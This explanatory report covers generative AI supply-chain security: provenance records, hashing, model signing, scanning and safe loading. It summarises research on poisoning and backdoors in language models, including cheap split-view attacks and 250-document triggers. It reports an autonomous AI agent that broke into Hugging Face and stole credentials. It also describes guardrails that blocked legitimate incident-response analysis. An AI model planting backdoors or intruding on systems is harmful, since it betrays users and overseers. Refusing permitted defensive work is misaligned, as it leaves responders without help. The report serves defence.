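# Layered defences for generative AI: provenance records, artifact scanning, safe loading and runtime monitoring

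## What a generative AI pipeline is and what content filters miss

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in answer to a request. It relies on a model, a very large collection of numbers that a developer has adjusted on examples until the outputs are useful. A model does nothing on its own. Other programs, written by many different people, collect the examples, run the training, store the result, open it on a server and carry requests to it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) picked 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in such a system. They found that these projects depend on 11,508 further software packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. For each line that an operator chooses directly, dependencies add nearly four more.

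In this report, a generative AI pipeline includes data collection, training, packaging, distribution, loading and daily operation, together with the people and organisations at each stage. An artifact is any file that moves through the pipeline, such as a dataset, model, settings file or software package. The best-known safeguard for generative AI is the content filter, which checks the text or images that enter or leave a model. It covers only one point near the end of the pipeline, and attackers can exploit the others.

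### From a public hub to a customer

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies. It can't afford to train a model from scratch, so its engineers choose an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained numbers for anyone to run. They get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. This is usually Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and which NVIDIA agreed to buy in September 2026. In January, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, put the number of public model repositories there at around 2.1 million, which they already thought too many to review by hand. In November, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389.

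The download consists of several files. The weights are the numbers learned in training, often billions of them. The tokenizer is a set of rules for cutting text into the short units that the model handles as numbers, and it comes with the weights because the two must share a vocabulary. The configuration is a short text file that describes the model's structure so that the loading program can build it. Some models also come with Python code, for example because the developer invented a way of encoding word order that a configuration file cannot describe. Without the code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand.

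To use these files, a program must deserialize them, which means turning the stored bytes back into objects in memory. In some formats, this step can run code hidden in the file.

The engineers then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the company's conversations with customers, and put the result on rented servers. Every stage involves a handover from one party to another.

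| Stage | What changes hands, and from whom | What the receiver takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Websites, data vendors and paid annotators supply the developer's dataset | Nobody has tampered with the data |
| Publication | The developer uploads weights, tokenizer, configuration and perhaps code to the hub | The account really belongs to the developer, and the files do no harm |
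| Download | The hub delivers the files to the insurer's engineers | The developer made these files, and by the method described on the model's page |
| Loading | Volunteers and companies supply the open-source packages that open the files | The packages are genuine and their default settings are safe |
| Fine-tuning | Claims staff and a labelling contractor supply sample conversations | The samples are honest and the labels correct |
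| Deployment | The insurer's build system sends a packaged copy of everything to a cloud provider | The build system is clean and its credentials are still secret |
| Operation | The assistant answers customers, and the insurer keeps the logs for later training | The model answering today is the one the engineers tested |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the chain differently, into eight stages, partly because it lists the documents a model can look up and the tools it can use separately. The insurer's assistant has no such documents or tools.

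Most entries in the right-hand column concern people and organisations as much as files. Treating the system as socio-technical means recognising that its security depends on who does each check and who assumes that somebody else has done it. Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle of such assumptions, in which users trust the platform's reputation and default settings, the platform trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to isolate and verify what they upload.

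In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models, about 22%, in 5,040 repositories. They then analysed how 1,156 Python files from these projects loaded the models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's identity or integrity. Where the code did contain a condition, it tested such things as whether a copy was already on disk.

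These figures may overstate the problem. The most frequently referenced model is one that Hugging Face uses for its own automated tests, and a flagged model is not always exploitable. The method also looks for recurring patterns, so it could miss the occasional project that does check. Even so, these caveats are unlikely to account for the whole result, and unsafe models also spread through fine-tuning. One flagged sentiment classifier appears in 449 repositories and has 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. If the insurer's engineers fine-tuned a model like that, their version could inherit the unsafe format.

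### What a filter on prompts and outputs checks

In a typical design, described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classification models check each prompt (what the user sends) and each completion (what the model returns) for specific categories of harmful content, and the system acts on what they detect. At the insurer, a filter might hold back an abusive reply or stop a customer who asks for help in threatening a claims adjuster. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that prompt filters catch some attacks, but attackers can get round them and they also block some harmless requests. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists common defences for each stage of the chain and includes content filtering only at the last stage, where people use the model.

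Even a perfect content filter would not stop some attacks. On 24 November 2026 a new account on Hugging Face published what looked like a tuned version of a small Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an account of research by the security company JFrog, describes the files as a program for stealing credentials. If the insurer's engineers had loaded this model with the setting that lets a repository run its own code, the program would have started before the loader read any weights. The filter would have had no prompt or reply to classify at that point. Hugging Face disabled the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims, but the hub had shown no warning for another model from the same account.

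Now suppose that the downloaded model has not been tampered with but the sample conversations have. Someone at the labelling contractor adds examples in which the assistant recommends one particular repair garage whenever a customer mentions hail. After fine-tuning, the assistant does the same. Planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves is called poisoning. A question about hail and a polite sentence naming a garage are both harmless, so the filter passes them. It might catch the planted behaviour only if that behaviour fell into one of its categories, such as abuse. Testing before release may also miss the problem, since a model with a planted trigger can do well on standard benchmarks, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out.

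An intruder with stolen server credentials can do harm without sending the model a prompt. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that early in 2026, attackers compromised the build process of LiteLLM, a package that applications use to pass requests to language models. They published a release that sent out cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets from the machines running it. With the insurer's credentials, an intruder could copy customer records or replace the model file.

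An intruder stole credentials from Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) later identified it as a model that OpenAI was testing. Staff noticed the intrusion through security telemetry, the records that servers keep of their own activity. Content filters played no part until staff gave the attack logs to commercial models for analysis. The providers' guardrails then blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

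### Four layers and their questions

Provenance records, artifact scanning, safe loading and runtime monitoring each address a different problem that content filters miss. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, recommends all four.

A provenance record states where an artifact came from and how its producer made it. Two cryptographic tools support it, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. A signature proves that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes two schemes in common use. A record under SLSA, a specification for software builds, lists who or what performed the build, the instructions and settings,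 and the hashes of the inputs. Sigstore, a signing service, ties each signature to an online identity and enters it in a public log, so developers don't have to guard a long-lived key. If the signature is valid, the insurer knows that its download is what the holder of that identity approved. NCSC-NZ warns that such checks do not cover changes made before publication.

A scanner checks an artifact for signs of malice before anyone uses it. This can help where a signature cannot, for instance when an attacker has taken over a respected developer's account and signs as the developer. Scanners also miss some malicious files. NCSC-NZ cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept reaching popular sharing platforms without a warning.

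Safe loading means using formats and loaders designed so that opening a model file cannot run code hidden in it. Engineers then do not have to judge whether the file contains a hostile program. NCSC-NZ finds that these formats rarely have significant downsides and advises organisations to use them where possible. They help less with models that need their own Python code, and they do not protect against poisoned training data.

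Runtime monitoring is the continuous observation of a deployed system's outputs, processes, network traffic and access to credentials. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want operators to log far more than prompts and completions, including which model version produced each answer and any documents the model retrieved. An alarm that sounds when the insurer's model server contacts an unfamiliar address could expose credential-stealing malware that every earlier check had missed, but only after the theft had begun.

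An organisation can also combine the evidence from these layers in one decision to admit or block an artifact, as Tan and colleagues propose.

### Why ordinary software defences fit AI imperfectly

Hashes, signatures and build records come from conventional software, and Cesarano and Monperrus argue that they do not transfer well to generative AI. An engineer can read a script or a settings file and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a file of weights, whose behaviour comes from the training data and a partly random process. The defences therefore have to record more about how the file was made, which is difficult.

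A reproducible build is a strong check on conventional software. The same source code and tools should produce the same file down to the last bit, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes to detect tampering. This check does not work for model training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors do many such sums in parallel, in an order that varies from run to run, and the differences compound over millions of training steps.

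A hash can show that the insurer received the right file, but not how the developer made it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with hidden behaviour. The model leaves the cluster with valid signed records. If a suspicious outsider repeats the training on clean machines, the hashes will differ, but they would have differed even without an attack.

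NCSC-NZ recommends reproducible builds for models, with users assembling the final model from its components and verifying it by checksum. This can work for steps that always give the same output, such as converting a file from one format to another, but it cannot work for training. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps by hash and reserving signed statements about the process for the training step, where nothing better is available.

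A model can also have more than one parent, because developers can merge the weights of several models or train a small model to imitate a larger one. A SLSA record has room for the hashes of several ingredients and could presumably name two parent models, so Cesarano and Monperrus seem to go too far in saying that existing record formats, including SLSA, cannot represent this. A harder problem is that the parents often have no usable records of their own. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned pictures. Developers had trained several image generators on it, including Stable Diffusion. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically.

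Finally, the parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no file records. Suppose the insurer's engineers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged original model. The adapter works properly only with the exact version it was trained on. If the developer later uploads a revised model and the insurer's servers fetch it automatically, no installer will report a mismatch, as one would with two incompatible software packages. The assistant keeps running and its answers are still fluent, but some are now wrong. The usual dashboards track speed and error rates, which both look normal. The engineers can guard against this case by fixing the download to one revision, which Hugging Face recommends in its documentation but does not enforce. Cesarano and Monperrus would go further and have operators pin the whole assembly, including prompts and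 filter settings, and tag every answer with the versions that produced it.

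## Poisoned training data and records of where data came from

Many of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, consists of addresses and captions, and anyone who wants to train a model on it must download the pictures from the websites that host them. Publishers share lists because the images take up a lot of storage, several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, and because distributing copies could breach copyright or privacy law. But months or years can pass between a picture being listed and a developer downloading it, and in that time whoever controls the website can put a different picture at the same address.

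Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how cheaply an outsider could gain that control. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anybody can register it and decide what appears at every address under it. The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced the ones that had expired. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 of about 408 million) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000 of about 747 million).

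Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs, expired domains had hosted 6.5% of the images. New lists are exposed too. An attacker with $1,000 could have taken over 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because the list had taken nearly a year to compile and some domains added early had expired by then.

Poisoning such small shares of a dataset can be enough to change how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of their trials, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they had picked for it. When they tried instead to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

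The researchers confirmed that people were still downloading these lists by buying six expired domains from each dataset and logging the requests that arrived. Their server returned only an error message, but an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this and found none. In one dataset, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the researchers could check only a few thousand of the more than four million domains in LAION-400M that hosted at least one changed image.

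### Hashing each item

Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the developer see different things at the same address. The publisher can include a hash of each image in the list, computed when the image is listed. The developer's download program then hashes whatever arrives and discards the image if the two hashes differ. This prevents the attack because someone who has taken over the domain cannot make a different picture produce the same hash.

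After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the datasets added hashes of their images. The researchers also wrote a checking option for img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the downloads they had logged. Hashes help only if someone checks the downloaded images against them. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The hashes also have to cover the images themselves. One version of LAION-5B had hashes, but they covered the text of the address and caption, so a swapped picture would have passed the check.

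Checking every item against a hash also rejects harmless edits, because any change to a file breaks the match. Websites routinely resize images, crop them or save them in newer formats. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images, and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who required a match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available, though nearly all of them had probably changed for harmless reasons.

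A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized copy still matches. COYO-700M includes hashes of this type. But an attacker can alter a malicious picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so checking these hashes would catch accidental changes better than attacks. The developer therefore has to choose between a stricter hash, which loses data by rejecting harmless changes such as resizing, and a perceptual hash, which an attacker can get past. Some developers can avoid this choice by training on a copy that they or someone they trust saved and hashed early.

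Even then, the hash can only show whether the data has changed since the hash was computed. Many text datasets include Wikipedia, whose operator regularly publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the vandalised version stays in the published copy, and the copy's hash is still valid. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring account bans and limits on editing speed, which would reduce the figure. Delaying publication is a better defence here. The researchers estimated that holding each copy for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would remove about 90% of the malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

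### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. The paper, published in October 2025 by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, is evidence against the view that scale protects large models. Researchers used to measure the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, and 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

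The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models need more text, so the training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the short units into which a tokenizer cuts text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger was a fixed phrase, and the behaviour was to produce gibberish after it. Gibberish does little harm, but it is easy to measure during training.

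The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models still produced normal text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest training set.

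A spot check has almost no chance of finding something this rare. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the set would hold some 155 million documents, and one in 619,000 would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 1,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 0.16% chance of finding a poisoned one. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 1.85 million documents. At a minute each, that would take nearly 31,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. Finding one would still leave the other 249 in place, unless the reviewer recognised the pattern and searched for the rest. Spot checks are useful for estimating common faults, such as a labeller who gets one answer in twenty wrong, but they can't rule out deliberately planted documents.

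A program that checks every document is more likely to work, and it doesn't have to catch every poisoned one. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, a number that failed in these experiments. Random gibberish is fairly easy for software to recognise, but ordinary sentences that recommend a particular garage would be much harder. An attacker who expected some documents to be removed could also plant more.

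Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-trained model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples they needed. The engineers at the insurer from the previous section therefore could not count on honest conversations from the claims staff to dilute the ones a labelling contractor had planted.

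Content filters can also be poisoned, because developers train them on examples. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied models of the kind Anthropic uses to screen harmful requests and replies. They too found that the same small number of poisoned examples could install a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always constant, however. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* tested a different kind of poison and found that the share of poisoned examples did matter. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. The effect of clean data evidently depends on the attack, so a developer should not assume that adding more will help or that it won't.

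Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They did not try more complicated behaviour, such as an AI agent that takes malicious actions in particular circumstances, which might need more examples. Their largest model was also small by the standards of today's leading systems. Larger size may not protect a model, though. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which tested poisoned fine-tuning on 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models were significantly more susceptible. Souly and colleagues added the poisoned documents directly to the training sets, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past whatever collection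 and filtering the developer uses.

### What goes into a provenance record

A developer can keep track of where 155 million documents came from, even though nobody can read them all. A useful provenance record for data gives the source, date, licence, processing steps and a hash.

In 2023 the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed a common format for most of this in its release on *Data Provenance Standards*. The eight standards cover a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections, generation date, type, generation method, intended use and lineage, meaning the earlier datasets it descends from. Each dataset also gets a unique identifier for its record. The standards body OASIS Open's *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025) announced a technical committee to turn version 1.0.0 into a formal standard, with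 backing from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. According to its *Call for Participation*, the committee wants organisations to label data down to individual tables and columns.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even a free open-source one, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers must publish the summary by the release date for models released since 2 August 2025, and by August 2027 for older models. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

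The table compares the two formats with a record that the insurer might keep for its sample conversations.

| Field | Data & Trust Alliance standards | EU template | Possible entry at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source of the dataset | Names of large public datasets, a list of the largest domains crawled, and mostly general descriptions of the rest | Claims department, and a named labelling contractor |
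| Date | Date of generation | Months in which the developer's crawler ran, and the latest month in which the developer obtained data | Conversations from January to March, labels from April |
| Licence | Legal rights, privacy, intended use and restrictions | Whether the developer has signed commercial licences, and for which types of content | Customer consent for internal training only |
| Processing steps | Method of generation, and lineage | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Names deleted, duplicates removed, labels added |
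| Hash | Not among the eight standards | Not required | One for each conversation and one for the whole file |

The EU summary is too coarse for a security check. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes for the amount of data, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That box would cover both the largest training set in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and one nearly 40 times its size. Developers list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content, and smaller companies may list fewer, so most of the small websites that an attacker could take over cheaply may never appear. A list of large sources is still useful for the Commission's purpose, which was not to catch poisoning but to help copyright holders, people whose personal data may be in the training set, researchers and others exercise their rights without exposing developers'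 trade secrets.

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, its provenance record needs more than one date. A developer may download an image years after the publisher listed it, and in a split-view attack, the attacker changes the content at that address in between. A record with only the publisher's date may describe images the developer never received, so the developer should also record the download date and hashes of the downloaded files.

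### Known bytes from an unknown hand

If the insurer's record is complete and unaltered, the engineers can confirm that their file contains exactly the bytes the record describes. If they also have a trustworthy way to link the record to the supplier, such as a signature, they can establish who supplied the file, but not whether the supplier was honest or competent.

Every field in a provenance record can be true even though the data are poisoned. In the case of the planted conversations about hail, the record correctly names the contractor, the dates are right, the licence is in order, and the hash matches because the contractor computed it after adding the conversations. The same would be true of a dataset that runs code on the machine that processes it, like the one used against Hugging Face in July 2026.

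The source field can also mislead when a domain expires and someone else buys it. The picture still comes from the listed address, but the new owner may have replaced it. The hash exposes the change if the publisher computed it before the sale. The fields of a record protect against different things, and the hash is the only one that depends on the content itself.

Carlini and colleagues point out that their defence assumes an honest publisher who gives everyone the same list. They suggest recording the addresses, captions and hashes in public logs, like those that already exist for the certificates of secure websites. A publisher, or an intruder in the publisher's systems, could then no longer give one customer a doctored list without leaving evidence. The log would not reveal a bad list that everyone received, although more people would be in a position to notice it.

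The EU summaries depend largely on developers reporting honestly. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check individual works to see whether the developer trained on them.

Records are most valuable after something has gone wrong. If a competing garage complains and the insurer's engineers find the planted conversations, a record for each batch lets them see what else the contractor supplied, which models they trained on its data and which of those are still in service. They can then retrain without that material. Nobody could do this for LAION-5B. Records can also discourage misconduct, since a contractor has more to lose if it knows that every batch carries its name.

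### Data that passes the screen

A record of where data came from does not show that the content is harmless, so developers also screen it, usually with software that includes other language models. Two studies from late 2026 show how this screening can fail.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a screen similar to ones that Anthropic uses on its own training data. They told a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to write examples that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

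The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage by letting it practise against the screen it had to beat, which an outside supplier normally could not do. The screen is only one of several defences at Anthropic, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Even so, the result limits what a developer can conclude from a clean report. A screen will stop careless or crude material, but it gives much weaker assurance against someone who can keep submitting data and learn which samples fail. The insurer could make this harder by telling its contractor that a batch was rejected but not which conversations caused it. Anthropic can use the examples that got through to test and improve later screens.

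*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that had little or no effect when a model was trained on it alone, but created a backdoor when clean data of a similar kind was added. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was harmless: answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned examples never did this. With the clean examples added, it answered in German up to 72% of the time when the trigger was present, and never in the tests without it. The effect was smaller in an experiment with harmful behaviour, where the share of misaligned answers in the presence of the trigger rose from about 7% to 16%.

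Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. If all the training examples contain the trigger, training gives the model little basis for connecting the planted behaviour with it. Adding similar examples that have neither the trigger nor the behaviour makes the trigger the feature that distinguishes the poisoned ones. The researchers present this as a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain everything they saw. For instance, one of their models learned the behaviour without any clean data when there were enough poisoned examples.

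The language experiments used two small open-weight models and poisoned data that the researchers built or chose themselves. They did not test the original training of a model or full fine-tuning of a larger one, so it is too early to say how often this would happen by accident, or how well an attacker could exploit it against a leading system. They do show that testing a batch of data on its own, a common check, is unsound. The insurer might train a trial model on the contractor's conversations alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing them with conversations from the claims staff. The trial has to use the full mixture, and even then the engineers may not know which trigger to look for.

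The provenance record should also include the exact proportions in which the sources were mixed. The EU template does not require developers to disclose these, but an internal record can list them with a hash of each part, so that engineers can later rebuild the same training set and investigate it.

Clarke and colleagues suggest a precaution they have not yet tried. Before combining data from several sources, a developer could remove or standardise anything that marks where an example came from, such as a supplier's template or a tag naming the model that wrote it. This would remove some features that could serve as triggers. The developer would then have to keep the source information in a separate record that auditors can read but the model never sees during training.

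## What a signature on a model or package proves

A hash lets the insurer's engineers confirm that a model arrived unaltered, provided they can trust the place where they found the hash. If the developer publishes the hash on the model's page, an attacker who can replace the model file can probably replace the hash too. A signature deals with this problem. The developer's signing program uses a private key, a secret number, to produce a code that fits one particular set of bytes. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, but an attacker who alters the file can't sign it in the developer's name without stealing the private key or taking over the system that uses it.

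Signing was common for software packages before it reached AI models. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (April 2025) announced a signing library from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. They noted that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle did not show whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had meant to train. In June the foundation published the library's format as a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

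### One signature for a folder of files

A model usually consists of several files, and a single weight file can run to tens of gigabytes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how one signature can cover them all:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
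2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
5. Before anyone uses the model, the recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list.

Signing each file separately would be simpler but weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files from different versions. If someone paired this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, every signature would be valid and the model might produce nonsense. The manifest prevents this by covering the files as a set. It also saves time because a program can hash several files at once.

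A signature's protection lasts from when the developer signs until the recipient verifies. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, wants developers to sign as soon as training finishes because an insider could alter the model before publication. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises recipients to verify after downloading and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

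### One changed byte

Suppose the insurer's model has four weight files, and one byte of the third changes during the download. If the model stores each weight in two bytes, the change affects one number among billions. The assistant would probably answer customers exactly as before, so ordinary tests would not reveal the change.

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the letter "a" into a 64-character hash that begins ca978112, and "b" into one that begins 3e23e816. Even a small change to a large file produces a very different hash. The verification program finds that the third file's hash differs from the one in the manifest and rejects the whole model, although the other files match.

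An attacker who changed the byte on purpose could edit the manifest to list the new hash, but the developer's signature would then no longer match the manifest. The attacker could re-sign the manifest, but only under a different identity.

In a Red Hat demonstration, the reader signs a small IBM model from Hugging Face, verifies it, deletes its configuration file and verifies it again. The second check fails with the message "Signature mismatch". A damaged disk or an interrupted download could produce the same failure, so engineers would still have to find the cause.

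### Signing with a login

Developers who use Sigstore, the signing service from the first section, don't have to guard a long-lived key, because its "keyless" signing uses a key only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps for signing a model. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate tied to that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the developer publishes the model with proof of the log entry.

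The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains useful because the log entry includes the time. A recipient can check years later that the certificate was valid when the developer used it.

Anyone can search the log, so a company can watch it for models signed in its name. Sigstore presents this as a defence against a rogue insider, although it works only if somebody is watching. Google (2025), which recommends Sigstore as the default for signing models, argues that the log makes split-view attacks impossible, so every user gets the same model. That seems too strong, because a dishonest developer could still sign a different version for each customer. The log would contain the evidence, but someone would have to notice it, as with the public logs that Carlini and colleagues suggested for datasets.

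Keyless signing also makes login security more important, because an intruder who takes over the developer's account or the automated job can obtain a genuine certificate in the developer's name.

### A valid signature from the wrong person

If the insurer wants a model from a developer called Northlake, an attacker could open a hub account called Northlake-Official, upload an altered copy of the model and sign it with their own login. The signature would be valid, matching the uploaded copy exactly and naming the attacker as the signer.

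Whether the engineers notice depends on which identity they check for. For a Sigstore signature, the OMS verification command requires the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it. The check fails if the engineers enter the identity that Northlake gives on its own website, but succeeds if they copy the one on the attacker's model page. A badge marked only "signed" would not help them, because it doesn't identify the signer.

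The attacker could also sign Northlake's model without changing it. Similarly, in Red Hat's demonstration, each reader signs IBM's model with their own login, and the verification succeeds. A signature shows who approved the bytes, who may not be the person who made them. CoSAI argues that if a developer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that developer's. This is true only for recipients who know the developer's signing identity and reject any model not signed with it.

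A valid signature proves that the signer made a claim about a model, but the signer may be mistaken or lying. CoSAI therefore asks recipients to decide which identities they trust before they check any signature. It distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

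For all of these claims, a signature binds an identity to particular bytes but doesn't show whether those bytes are safe.

### Which hubs sign and check models

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge, and customers can check the signatures with the open-source OMS tool. In the manual procedure described in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the check. NVIDIA's ready-made model servers automatically compare checksums, which are hashes used to detect damaged files, but customers have to verify the signature themselves.

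The catalogue includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature does not reveal earlier tampering. The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's servers, so an intruder who controlled them might replace the model, signature and certificate together. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

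CoSAI defines three maturity levels for signing. At the first level, a signature ties a model's files to an identity, as in NVIDIA's catalogue. The second links a model's signature to those of the models or data it came from, so the insurer could trace its fine-tuned version to the original. The third adds signed details of how the developer built and tested the model, which software can check against an organisation's rules. Most organisations will have suppliers at different levels, and CoSAI expects their systems to accept partial evidence when a supplier offers nothing better.

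Kaggle, Google's model hub, has prototyped automatic signing that doesn't require developers to change how they work. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. The signature identifies the account that uploaded the model, but it would not reveal that the account was stolen or that somebody altered the model before the upload.

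Hugging Face does not appear to verify OMS signatures on the models it hosts. In April 2025 Red Hat said it hoped for integration with Hugging Face, but the OpenSSF case study three months later named only NGC and Kaggle. Signatures also don't help people who never check them, and failing to check seems to be common in the GitHub projects that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

Nobody seems to have counted how many public models are signed. The closest measurements are of commits, which are recorded changes to source code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits and found valid signatures on 33%. Many of these came from bots or from GitHub's website, which signs changes automatically. Among commits that people pushed themselves, the rate was 9.65%. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) covered 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59%. Only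 about one commit in 26,000 had the type of signature that includes Sigstore's.

Developers release models far less often than they change code, so source code is an imperfect guide to models. But the difference between automatic and manual signing suggests that Kaggle's approach would achieve much more than asking every developer to install a tool.

### Compressed copies that the signature does not cover

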